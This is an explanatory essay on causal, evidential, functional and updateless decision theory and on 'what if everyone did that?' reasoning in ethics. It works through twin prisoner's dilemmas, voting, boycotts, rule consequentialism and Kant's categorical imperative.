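# Choosing a rule for everyone: functional and policy-level decision theory when existence depends on the rule

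## Four ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when the outcome depends partly on things she does not know or control. Its best-known principle is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. In ethics, a choice can also be evaluated by universalizing it, which means judging it by what would follow if everyone in some group acted on the same rule. A parent does this when asking a child who drops litter, "What if everyone did that?"

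Since about 2009, several writers have proposed decision theories that address a similar question. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent considers what would happen if every instance of her decision procedure gave a certain output. In policy-level choice, she considers which complete plan would have been best before she learned her situation. Neither idea requires a moral motive, so an entirely selfish agent could use both.

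These questions often have the same answer, but their answers can differ in existence-dependent cases, where the rule or policy that people adopt affects whether the chooser or anyone else ever lives. For example, if a woman's parents had followed a strict rule against having children, she would not exist to choose a rule for herself. Working through such cases requires exact versions of four methods: causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, functional decision theory (which has a policy-level form) and universalizing.

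### Evidence and causes

A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options, states are background conditions outside her direct control, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. A utility function u measures how much she values each outcome, and a probability function Pr measures how strongly she believes each hypothesis. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by a probability. For example, a bet on a fair coin that yields a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected utility of 5.

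Decision theorists disagree about which probability should serve as the weight. Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, write the rival theories in one notation, in which o(a, s) is the outcome of act a in state s and the sum runs over all the states. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given everything the agent knows. Its weight is the probability of the state given that I act:

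EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s | a) · u(o(a, s))

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its weight is the probability that the state would obtain if I acted:

EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(a □→ s) · u(o(a, s))

The boxed arrow means "if I were to do a, s would obtain", read causally. When the act has no influence on the state, Pr(a □→ s) equals Pr(s).

Greene and Levinstein illustrate the difference with vitamins. A report finds that people who take a daily multivitamin get kidney disease much less often than others, but that the vitamins do nothing for the kidneys. A genetic predisposition both protects people from the disease and inclines them to take vitamins. Health is worth 10 to the agent, illness is worth 1, and the vitamins cost her 1 either way. Suppose her probability of having the predisposition is 0.6 given that she takes the vitamins and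 0.4 given that she does not. Under EDT, taking them is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.4 and abstaining is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so she should take them. Under CDT, she should not, because her choice doesn't affect her genes and abstaining leaves her better off by 1 whether or not she has the predisposition.

Most philosophers side with CDT here. Some defenders of EDT reply that a real agent could notice her inclination to take vitamins before she acted, and would then learn nothing more about her genes from the act.

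### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a theory that agrees with CDT about the vitamins and often with EDT elsewhere. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later presented it in a philosophy journal. The agent chooses the output that would be best if every instance of her decision function gave it. In Greene and Levinstein's notation:

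EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(MyAlg(input) = a □→ s) · u(o(a, s))

MyAlg is the agent's decision algorithm, the procedure that takes in her beliefs, her aims and a description of the problem and returns an act. Each state is now weighted by the probability that it would obtain if MyAlg were to output the act. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a discussion from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the theory originated, summarizes the rule as picking the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

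This differs from CDT only if something depends on the agent's output without her act causing it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows the same number. Two decisions can be linked in the same way because the same procedure, or a similar one, produces both. This link is called algorithmic dependence or, in Yudkowsky and Soares's term, subjunctive dependence.

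An FDT agent takes account of ordinary causal dependence, just as a CDT agent does. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone does not count as dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, since buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

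The two kinds of agent therefore imagine alternatives in much the same way. A CDT agent imagines her act changing, along with everything it causes, and holds the rest of the world fixed. An FDT agent imagines the output of her function changing, along with everything that depends on that output. Her genes contain no instance of her function, so, like the CDT agent, she doesn't spend money on vitamins. In everyday problems, where an act is correlated only with its effects, all three theories give the same answer.

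FDT has a difficulty that CDT lacks. It requires supposing that a fixed function gives a different output for the same input, which is impossible. Such a supposition is called a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from one. Schwarz, who had refereed their paper, rejects the theory as a whole in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

### Policies and updateless choice

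A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each situation the agent might observe. "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, and leave it at home if the forecast is sun" is a policy. With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies. In policy-level choice, the agent picks the best policy and then performs the act it assigns to her situation, instead of picking the best act for that situation alone.

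McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for this:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy, a mapping from inputs to outputs. E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. The sum runs over all possible histories. Before she looks at any input, the agent finds the policy f* with the highest sum. When she receives input X, she returns f*(X).

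Because the ranking comes before the observation, it uses the probabilities the agent held beforehand. A theory that ranks policies this way is called updateless. The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Despite the name, an updateless agent does use what she sees. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. As each ball comes out, the agent must state a probability that it is red, and she scores better the more probability she gave to the true colour. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball has come out, she says 4/9, just as she would if she updated her beliefs in the ordinary way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that acting on one's updated beliefs is usually the best policy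 anyway. The exceptions arise when other people's behaviour depends on what the agent would do if she saw a certain thing.

Dropping the update and choosing whole policies are separate steps. Dai's first version took only the first step. The agent judged each act by her earlier probabilities, but one act at a time. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of what can go wrong. The agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $10 and $20. The organizer simulates what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ.

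Suppose the coin shows heads, and she treats her answer to tails as unaffected by her present choice. Let q be her probability that she would answer $20 on tails. Choosing $20 is then worth 20q and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so she will take $10, and fail to coordinate with herself, whenever q is below 1/3. An agent who ranks whole policies, as in Dai's revised theory, compares "$20 on either side", worth 20, with "$10 on either side", worth 10, and two mixed plans worth nothing, so she always takes $20.

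FDT has an act version and a policy version. In the act version, which is the formula with MyAlg, the agent varies only her output for the input she has received. In the policy version, she varies the whole mapping from inputs to acts and then applies the best mapping to her input. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version but set out the act version, because the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which they discuss. Greene and Levinstein also use the act version, because its similarity to CDT is easier to see. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, a CDT agent who sees something new revises her probabilities, whereas an FDT agent, even in the act version, changes which output she varies.

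Policy-level choice is compatible with CDT as well as FDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT in which the agent ranks policies by their causal effects. Whether to rank acts or policies is therefore a separate question from which links between a choice and the world should count.

### Universalizability and generalization

Moral philosophers have used similar words for two different ideas. In 1955 the British philosopher R. M. Hare introduced the term "universalizability" for the thesis that like cases call for like moral verdicts. If an act is right for one person and wrong for another, their situations must differ in some way beyond involving different people. The thesis doesn't determine what the verdict should be. A man satisfies it if he thinks it fine to take a short cut across a newly seeded lawn, and equally fine for anyone else in his position.

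The philosopher Marcus Singer, who began writing on the subject at about the same time, asked what would happen if everyone took the short cut. He argued that if the result would be disastrous, no one ought to do it. Greene and Levinstein propose using "universalizability" for Hare's thesis and "generalization" for Singer's question. They note that standard act consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, appears to respect universalizability but does not generalize. One more person crossing the lawn does no harm, so an act consequentialist may let each walker cross, and the grass will die. Hare did not separate the two ideas this sharply, and wrote in 1981 that the requirement to universalize our prescriptions generates utilitarianism.

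Universalizing, despite its name, applies Singer's question rather than Hare's thesis. The agent compares rules by what would result if everyone in some group followed each one, then acts on the best rule. She has to decide who belongs to the group. She also tends to assume that its members exist whichever rule they follow, which is false when their existence depends on the rule.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

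All of these methods can be applied to one small problem. In Greene and Levinstein's version, Aomame and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Aomame cares only about her own payout.

Under CDT, Aomame should defect. Let p be the probability that her twin cooperates. Nothing she does can affect p, so cooperating is worth 5p and defecting is worth 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. Defecting is worth 1 + 4p more, whatever p is. The twin reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets $1.

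Now let m be the probability that the twin's choice matches Aomame's, whichever choice she makes, and count that link as relevant. If she cooperates, she gets 5 when the choices match and 0 when they do not, so her expected payoff is 5m. If she defects, she gets 1 when they match and 10 when they do not, so her expected payoff is m + 10(1 − m), or 10 − 9m. Cooperation is therefore better only if m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. With a perfect twin, m is 1, and cooperating yields 5 while defecting yields 1. At m = 0.9, cooperating yields an expected 4.5 and defecting 1.9. At m = 0.6, cooperating yields 3 and defecting 4.6, so Aomame should defect even though she and her twin are more likely than not to choose alike.

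EDT and FDT agents can both reason this way, but they may assign m different values. An EDT agent counts anything that makes her twin's choice predictable from her own, while an FDT agent counts only predictability that comes from a shared or similar procedure. If the two women's choices tended to match only because of a coincidence in their circumstances, the match would be a reason to cooperate under EDT but not under FDT.

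The threshold also depends on the assumption that a match is equally likely after either choice. Greene and Levinstein imagine an opponent, Randolf, who chooses at random between following CDT and following FDT. Suppose he follows FDT with probability r, and that when he does, he makes the same choice as Aomame. When he follows CDT, he defects whatever she does. If she cooperates, he cooperates with probability r, and she expects 5r. If she defects, he always defects, and she gets 1. Cooperating is now better whenever r exceeds 1/5, so a weak link between their choices can be enough if the opponent would otherwise defect.

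A universalizer ignores m. She compares both women cooperating, which yields 5, with both defecting, which yields 1, and cooperates. She does so even at m = 0.6, where cooperating lowers her expected payoff by 1.6. She stipulates that both women follow one rule and asks which rule is better; her choice would be a mistake if she were instead predicting what her twin will do. She knows that her twin may well choose differently, and whether the stipulation still gives her a reason to act is a moral question that arithmetic cannot settle.

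The rule she picks could involve chance, such as telling everyone to roll dice. If both women cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 8p − 4p² dollars, which rises to 5 at p = 1, so certain cooperation is still the best common rule. If the lone defector's prize were any higher than $10, the best common rule would include some chance of defecting.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) arrives at the universalizer's comparison by a different route, starting from the idea that valid reasoning leads everyone to the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone settles what to do in a symmetric dilemma, then all rational players will give the same answer, and each need only ask which answer would be better if everyone gave it. Superrational thinkers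 take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each sent in a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) as their move in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one of the pair defected, the defector got $5 and the other player got nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all twenty had cooperated, and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen people defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Even among those six, one had tossed a coin and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

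With these payoffs the threshold for m happens to be 5/7 again. With a split of 14 to 6, 106 of the 190 pairs of friends made matching choices, or about 56 per cent, whereas the argument requires every pair to match. Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed how rational all the players were. That might have helped, but it would have changed the experiment, because superrationality is a claim about people who know that they all reason alike, and the friends did not know this.

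The argument for superrational cooperation, like the argument from FDT, thus depends on a connection between the players' choices. Without that connection, a superrational player has no reason to cooperate, while a universalizer's reason is unchanged. Yudkowsky (2010) presented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, as a formal version of superrationality.

Hofstadter also describes a dilemma in which no single act works as a rule for everyone. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them do. The best common rule is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number. Someone then wins about 38 per cent of the time. A person who rolls a different number will be tempted to send a telegram anyway,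 but if everyone gave in to that temptation, all twenty would send telegrams and nobody would win.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The agent's act and whatever it causes | Everything the act does not cause, including the twin's choice | Defect at every m |
| EDT | The act, and every belief that news of the act would change | What the agent already knows | Cooperate if m exceeds 5/7 |
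| FDT, act version | The function's output on the present input, and whatever depends on that output | Mere correlations, and the function's outputs on unrelated inputs | Cooperate if m exceeds 5/7, where m reflects only similar procedures |
| FDT, policy version | The whole plan, and whatever depends on any part of it | Mere correlations, and the probabilities held before the observation | Same as the act version, since there is nothing to observe |
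| Universalizing | The rule that everyone in the group follows | The circumstances and, usually, who is in the group | Cooperate at every m |

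## Voting and the question "what if everyone did that?"

Voting is a standard test of universalizing, because one vote almost never decides a large election. Greene and Levinstein describe a voter, Molly, who thinks that Stephen would do more for the general welfare as president than Leopold would. Getting to the polls is inconvenient, and she is nearly certain that her vote won't decide the result. If it doesn't, the only effect of staying at home is that she has an hour for something else, so an act consequentialist may well conclude that she should stay at home. But if enough of Stephen's supporters reason the same way, Stephen will lose. Philosophers call this a free-rider problem.

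### Singer's generalization argument

Singer's argument against free-riding has two premises. The first is that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, then not everyone ought to do it. The second is that if not everyone ought to do it, then nobody ought to do it without an adequate justification. In Molly's case, it would be bad if all of Stephen's supporters stayed at home, so not all of them ought to. Molly has no justification that the others lack, so she ought not to stay at home either.

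The argument proves too much unless something limits it. Lucey (2015), in *The Generalization Argument Defended*, lists four restrictions that Singer placed on it, and argues that the best-known counterexamples, due to David Keyt, fail because they ignore these restrictions:

- "Everyone" may mean everyone in a certain class, such as Stephen's supporters.
- The argument lapses if it is "invertible", which means that it would also be disastrous if nobody did the thing. If everyone farmed, there would be no doctors, but if nobody farmed, there would be no food, so nothing follows about whether a given person may farm.
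- It also lapses if it is "reiterable", which means that the same reasoning would rule out every alternative as well. If everyone ate dinner at six o'clock, nobody would be running the power stations, but the same is true of every other time, and people must eat at some time.
- Exceptions are possible. A voter who is too ill to travel has a justification that most other voters cannot claim.

These restrictions don't answer a more basic doubt. In *What would happen if everybody acted like me*, Ewing asks why the bad results of something that certainly will not happen should count against an act. A liar can reply, "My lying certainly will not make everybody tell lies", and Molly can reply that staying home will not keep anyone else home. A defender of universalizing must either find some link between Molly's decision and the other voters' decisions, or explain why the result of everyone staying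 home matters without one.

### Harsanyi's two kinds of utilitarian

The economist John Harsanyi treated the same problem as one of maximization. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), he says that act utilitarians and rule utilitarians both try to maximize social utility, but under different constraints. An act utilitarian chooses her best strategy while taking everyone else's as given, including those of other act utilitarians. A rule utilitarian chooses one strategy for all rule utilitarians at once. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), Harsanyi says that she must still take the strategies of non-utilitarians as given. People who follow custom or self-interest will not change their behaviour just because utilitarians have found a better rule. Harsanyi's "everyone" therefore includes only people who share a method of deciding.

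In Harsanyi's example, 1,000 voters favour an important measure and 800 votes are expected against it, so it needs 801 votes to pass. If the supporters are act utilitarians, each will take the trouble to vote only if she thinks that exactly 800 other supporters will vote. That is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If they are rule utilitarians, they compare "everybody votes" with "nobody votes", and they all vote.

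Harsanyi notes that this result holds only if the rule cannot involve chance. The supporters can do better if each of them votes with probability 0.85. About 850 will then turn out, the chance of falling short of 801 is well below one in ten thousand, and about 150 people are spared the trip.

Schwarz argues in *Consequentialism and voting* that Harsanyi underrates act utilitarians. In another of Harsanyi's examples, a measure passes only if all 1,000 of its supporters vote. Harsanyi claims that an act utilitarian will vote only if she is reasonably sure that the other 999 will. Schwarz supposes that passing the measure adds 2,000 to total utility and that each vote subtracts 1. If q is the probability that the other 999 all vote, then her voting adds 2,000q − 1 to expected total utility. She should therefore vote whenever q exceeds 1/2,000, even if she is almost certain that the others won't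 all vote.

Each voter can use this calculation to decide how to respond to her expectations, but not to decide what to expect. If all 1,000 expect the others to stay at home, they will all stay at home, and none of them could have done any good by voting alone. A comment on Schwarz's post describes another stable pattern, in which everyone votes with a certain probability, which is about 0.992 with Schwarz's numbers. The group then loses about 992 through voting at every election, while the measure passes only about once in 2,000 elections. Schwarz is tempted to require that rational agents aim for the best stable pattern, but concedes that standard decision theory contains no such requirement. Regan's *Utilitarianism and co-operation* is about the gap between what is best for each person to do and what is best for the group to do.

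Harsanyi thought rule utilitarianism had a more important advantage than coordination. A single broken promise does little to weaken people's trust in promises, so an act utilitarian may break one for a slight gain. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen under a rule that permitted such breaches, if everyone knew the rule. Harsanyi says she may assume they would, because anyone can work out which rule is best. People would then rely on promises less and do fewer favours in return for them. Harsanyi calls these the "noncausal logical implications" of adopting the rule. The phrase would also fit the algorithmic dependence that FDT recognizes.

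### Hooker's 90 per cent

Later rule consequentialists moved away from asking what would happen if everyone complied with a rule. In the best-known modern version, by the philosopher Brad Hooker, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. Hooker measures value in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and breaks ties in favor of the code closer to conventional morality. People who internalize a code are disposed to follow it, to feel guilt when they break it, and to resent others who do.

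The good lost in teaching a code counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives an example in which a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. If teaching the demanding code loses 7 units of good and teaching the simple one loses 1, the simple code does 1 unit more good overall.

Hooker takes "overwhelming majority" to mean 90 per cent. The figure cannot be 100 per cent, because if everyone had internalized the code there would be nobody to deter, and rules about punishment would take effort to teach and do no good. The best code for that world would leave them out, which would make it a poor guide to ours. But nothing in the theory favours 90 over 89 or 91. The philosopher Michael Ridge describes the number as "pulled out of thin air", and Hooker admits that it worries him. The Stanford Encyclopedia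 of Philosophy defends a figure of roughly that size as a compromise that is high enough to preserve the idea of rules for everyone and low enough to leave plenty of wrongdoing for the code to deal with.

Other rule consequentialists have tried to avoid fixing a single rate of acceptance. Ridge averages a code's value over every rate. Holly Smith considers a version that judges each code at whichever rate suits it best, and Dale Miller asks which code it would be best to teach to everyone, whatever rate of acceptance resulted. Greene and Levinstein think that these repairs lead further and further from the original question. When Molly asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, she wants to know what doing her part requires in this election, not what to teach the next generation.

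### Generalized act consequentialism

Greene and Levinstein therefore go back to evaluating acts and change the decision theory. Ordinary act consequentialism combines a theory of what is good with CDT, and their "generalized act consequentialism" keeps that theory of the good but replaces CDT with FDT. It uses the formula from the act version of FDT, with the moral value of each outcome in place of the agent's own utility.

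To apply it, Molly first describes her situation, including how she believes other voters decide. She then identifies her similarity group, the people whose decisions she treats as varying with her own. Next, she supposes that her algorithm returns "vote", so that everyone in the group votes while everyone else decides as before, and evaluates the result. She does the same for "stay at home" and chooses the output with the better result.

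Greene and Levinstein add a parameter called *sim* to FDT to determine who is in the group. At one extreme, only exact copies of the agent's procedure count. At the other, every decision procedure anywhere counts, since any two procedures are mathematically related in some way. Molly's group would normally fall between these extremes. She wants to know what would happen if Stephen's supporters stayed home, and she would be happy for Leopold's supporters to stay home.

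EDT can also link Molly's vote to other people's, but Greene and Levinstein argue that it includes irrelevant links too. Suppose Molly believes that Stephen will probably win only if the country is already heading for a depression that no president could prevent. Her vote for Stephen is then evidence that similar people are voting for him, and so that he will win and a depression is coming.

Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the verdict. Suppose a win for Stephen has a value of 5,000 and a depression has a value of −100,000. The probability of a depression is 0.6 if Stephen wins and 0.1 if Leopold does. The probability that Stephen wins is 0.7 given that Molly votes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The probability of a depression is then 0.45 given that she votes and 0.20 given that she doesn't. Under EDT, voting gains 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 from the better chance of a win and loses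 0.25 × 100,000 = 25,000 because her vote is evidence of a coming depression, so she should stay at home. Under FDT, the depression does not depend on what her algorithm returns. If the better chance of a win comes entirely from voters who reason as she does, voting is worth 2,500, minus the small disutility of the votes.

EDT also gives Molly no reason to vote once she is certain that the others will, because she then learns nothing new about them from her own vote. People who universalize usually want to do their part even then. Under FDT, her certainty makes no difference as long as the others' votes depend on a procedure like hers, because supposing that the procedure returned "stay at home" means supposing that they stayed at home too.

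Consumer boycotts have the same structure as voting. In Greene and Levinstein's example, a company called LexCorp runs a mine that makes local people ill, and the minerals power the factories that make a cola Jimmy likes. Only a boycott large enough to make the mine unprofitable would help anyone, because digging a little less would not reduce the illness. An act consequentialist who uses CDT buys a can because one can makes no difference. A generalized act consequentialist compares what would happen if everyone who reasons as Jimmy does bought the cola with what would happen if they all refused. On this view, Jimmy should refuse if there are enough of them to close the mine, but may buy the can if there are so few that even their joint refusal would achieve nothing.

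Another example is meant to show that the theory copes with change. Visitors to a beautiful beach like to take a pebble home. While visitors are few, a rule that allows this does no harm, and a rule consequentialist might teach it to the next generation. If the beach then becomes easy to reach, crowds who learned the old rule will strip it of pebbles. A more complicated rule could allow for this, but it would take more effort to teach. A generalized act consequentialist uses her present beliefs about how many similar people want pebbles, so her answer changes as soon as she learns about the crowds.

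The group's members need not all act alike, because the algorithm can respond to differences between them. Greene and Levinstein imagine Umberto, who is deciding whether to have children and believes that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of his similarity group do so. It would be disastrous if the algorithm led everyone in the group to have children. Under a better algorithm, each person has children only if their desire for them is in the top third of the group. Umberto therefore has to estimate how strong his desire is compared with the others'. Unlike Molly's choice, his also helps determine who will be born.

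### An election that is 200 votes short

The size of the similarity group can determine whether a supporter should vote. Suppose Stephen is 200 votes short of winning and 1,000 supporters, including Molly, have yet to decide whether to vote. A win is worth 5,000 in total, and each vote makes the voter worse off by 1. For now, assume that everyone outside the group Molly is considering stays at home. If all 1,000 stay at home, the net value is 0.

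| Whose votes Molly treats as varying | Net value if they follow the rule "vote" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her own (CDT) | −1 | She stays at home |
| A similarity group of 50 | −50 | All 50 stay at home |
| A similarity group of 300 | 5,000 − 300 = 4,700 | All 300 vote |
| All 1,000 supporters (universalizing) | 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 | She votes, whatever the others do |

A similarity group should vote if it has at least 200 members and fewer than 5,000. Below 200 it cannot win, and above 5,000 its members together give up more by voting than the win is worth.

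Universalizing elects the right candidate, but 800 more people vote than necessary. The net value would be 4,800 if exactly 200 people voted. No rule that tells everyone to do the same thing can pick out 200 of the 1,000 supporters, but a rule that includes chance can come close. If each supporter votes with probability 1/4, about 250 turn out, Stephen loses about once in ten thousand elections, and the expected net value is about 4,750.

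Molly will not know exactly how many people reason as she does. Suppose she thinks that her group has 300 members with probability r and 50 members otherwise. Voting is then worth 4,700r − 50(1 − r), or 4,750r − 50, which is positive if r is greater than 1/95. A chance of just over 1 per cent that her group is large enough therefore gives her enough reason to vote, because the effort 50 people would waste is so small compared with the value of a win.

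Suppose instead that Molly's group has 300 members and that 200 supporters outside it are certain to vote for reasons of their own. Stephen will win anyway, so the group's votes would only make the outcome worse by 300. Under generalized act consequentialism, all 300 members should stay at home, which means the whole group free-rides on the outsiders. A universalizer who counts all 1,000 supporters would still vote, because she compares the value of everyone voting (4,000) with that of no one voting (0). Generalized act consequentialism therefore rules out free-riding only among people who reason alike.

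### Is the similarity group a fact?

The theory's success with Molly depends on who belongs to her group, and Greene and Levinstein let the theorist decide this. They expect judgements about how tightly two algorithms are connected to depend partly on the verdicts one wants, and they propose setting *sim* to match "our moral convictions". This makes it unclear whether Molly discovers the connection or stipulates it.

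If it is a fact which people decide with Molly, she can be wrong about it. Suppose she treats 300 people as deciding with her, but only 50 of them reason in a relevantly similar way. She expects 4,700 and gets −50. Her moral convictions about who ought to do their part do not add any votes. On this reading, the theory has an answer to Ewing, because there is a real link between Molly's decision and other people's. But the theorist can no longer adjust the group to get a welcome verdict, and some verdicts will be unwelcome. For example, a person who reasons like nobody else has a similarity group of one, and may free-ride as much as any ordinary act consequentialist.

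If the dependence is stipulated, the theory can include everyone whom morality seems to require, but it loses its answer to Ewing. Saying that 300 votes "depend" on Molly's would mean only that she ought to decide as if they did, which is universalizing in FDT's notation. Greene and Levinstein's objection that Hooker's 90 per cent is arbitrary would also apply to the boundary of the group.

Greene and Levinstein reply that the question "What if everyone did that?" is itself vague about who "everyone" is, so a good model of it needs an adjustable part. They add that CDT has unsolved technical problems too, and that it requires agents to imagine small miracles in which their bodies move differently, although the past and the laws of nature imply that they will not. They argue that what matters is which suppositions are relevant to a decision, not which are more real.

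These replies defend *sim* well as a description of how people universalize, but they do much less to show that Molly's vote makes a difference to anyone else's. There may be some room to choose where the boundary of *sim* falls, since nobody has a settled account of when two imperfectly similar procedures would give the same output. But if moral convictions move the boundary further than that uncertainty allows, they are settling what the dependence between votes was supposed to settle.

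### The ideal-world objection

The choice between fact and stipulation also affects how well the theory answers a common objection to universalizing, which is that a rule can be excellent if everyone follows it but terrible if only some people do. Derek Parfit's example is pacifism. If nobody ever used violence, the world would be peaceful, but in the actual world a strict pacifist cannot protect the weak from a murderer. Adding an exception for self-defence doesn't solve the problem. If everyone complies, nobody uses violence first, so a test based only on full compliance rates "never use violence" the same as "never use violence unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can".

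Hooker's 90 per cent and its rivals are partly attempts to answer this objection by considering less ideal worlds. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski argues that they are aimed at the wrong source of the problem, which comes from judging an act by worlds that the agent cannot bring about, whether or not those worlds are ideal. Podgorski shows this with utility landmines, imaginary devices that release enormous good or harm when a precise condition is met.

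Suppose not everyone follows the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon every day". One mine will release endless good if everyone follows the rule, and another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others do not. The first mine makes this the best rule for everyone to follow, so a simple rule consequentialist does her jumping jack and destroys the universe. Judging rules by their effects at 90 per cent acceptance does not solve the problem, because the first mine could be set to go off at 90 per cent. Averaging the effects over all acceptance rates does not solve it either if the first mine goes off at every rate above 80 per cent and the actual rate is lower.

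A rule consequentialist could let the results of the agent's own act in her actual circumstances override every other consideration. But then, as Podgorski points out, for any rule that does worse than act consequentialism would in her circumstances, there is a better rule with an exception for just those circumstances, so the theory collapses into act consequentialism.

Podgorski's third test is that an agent's duties should not change when someone installs a "dud", a mine that nothing she does could set off. Suppose Stephen is now 1,500 votes short and cannot win, but a mine will release great good if all 1,000 supporters vote. Molly's real similarity group has 300 members, and the other 700 supporters will stay at home. A universalizer votes because of the mine, although it will not go off. So does a generalized act consequentialist who has stipulated a group of 1,000. A generalized act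 consequentialist who takes the group to be a matter of fact ignores the mine and stays at home.

If the mine would go off at 300 votes, Podgorski and a defender of FDT would disagree about what is up to Molly. Podgorski would call the mine a dud, since Molly can cast only one vote. The defender of FDT would call it live, because what her algorithm returns is up to her and the other 299 votes depend on it. The objection therefore works against generalized act consequentialism only if one already rejects algorithmic dependence, or if the theorist has included people in the group who don't really reason alike.

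Greene and Levinstein try to save rule consequentialism by finding better suppositions about what others would do. Perl, in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, tries to save it by removing from its foundations all suppositions about what would happen if everyone followed a rule. If we imagine that everyone is a pacifist, we imagine away the violence that might justify self-defence. Perl proposes instead to credit each rule with the actual good done by the acts it classifies as right. For example, a rule that requires fair trials and forbids a sheriff to frame an innocent person gets credit for the actual benefits of a trusted justice system, even though no single sheriff could create or destroy that trust.

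### Kant's imperative as decision theory

Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on a maxim (a principle of action) that they can also will to become a universal law. Tomasik's *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative* compares this with timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, and rewrites it as choosing the output that one can will for all instances of one's cognitive algorithm. Tomasik notes that Gary Drescher had already connected Kant's imperative with non-causal decision theory in *Good and Real* (2006).

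The same act can fall under many maxims, and the comparison is attractive because it suggests an answer to this old problem. Tomasik's example is a Democrat in a safe Californian district who works on election day instead of voting and donates the extra pay to campaigns that get people to vote in closer states. If every Democrat adopted the maxim "Donate instead of voting", none would vote and the party would lose. If they all adopted "Donate whenever that will produce more votes than voting yourself", people would donate until donating stopped being the better option, and the rest would vote. Only the second maxim passes the test, although this voter does the same thing under both.

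Tomasik takes the maxim to be whatever algorithm actually produces the decision, so the voter can't just pick a convenient description. This narrows the problem, but Tomasik admits that it remains unclear which algorithm a person is running, and that several may contribute to one choice. Depending on the algorithm, the voter's similarity group might include everyone who weighs pros and cons, or only the few who have compared votes with donations.

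The decision-theoretic reading also leaves out much of Kant. Tomasik includes a reader's correction that, for Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is her duty. On this view, telling the truth merely to avoid a quarrel has no moral worth. Someone who tries to save a life and accidentally kills three people may still have acted well. FDT ranks outputs by their expected results and does not assess motives.

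Kant's test also differs from FDT. To pass the first part, a maxim must be able to be a universal law without contradiction. Stealing presupposes property, so if everyone stole freely, there would be no property and therefore no stealing. Tomasik finds this suspicious because the same reasoning would condemn giving up bullying. If everyone gave it up, there would be no bullying left to give up. To pass the second part, the universal law must be one that a rational will, which Kant takes to be the same in everyone, could accept. FDT replaces that will with the agent's own utility function, which may be entirely selfish.

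For the same reason, the "ought" of FDT is conditional on what the agent values, whereas Kant thought that reason alone could bind everyone. Harsanyi rejected Kant's view and held that rational argument can establish only what to do *if* one wants to serve common human interests.

The ideal-world objection also applies to a reading closer to Kant. On one popular interpretation, a maxim fails if its aim would be frustrated in a world where everyone acted on it. Podgorski replies that a suitable mine could frustrate or rescue almost any aim in that world without changing anything in this one.

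### Kantian reasoning in game theory

Economists have borrowed Kant's question without most of the moral philosophy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. In the Kantian equilibrium that the economist John Roemer defines in *How We Cooperate* (2019), each player in a symmetric game instead asks which strategy she would like everyone to play.

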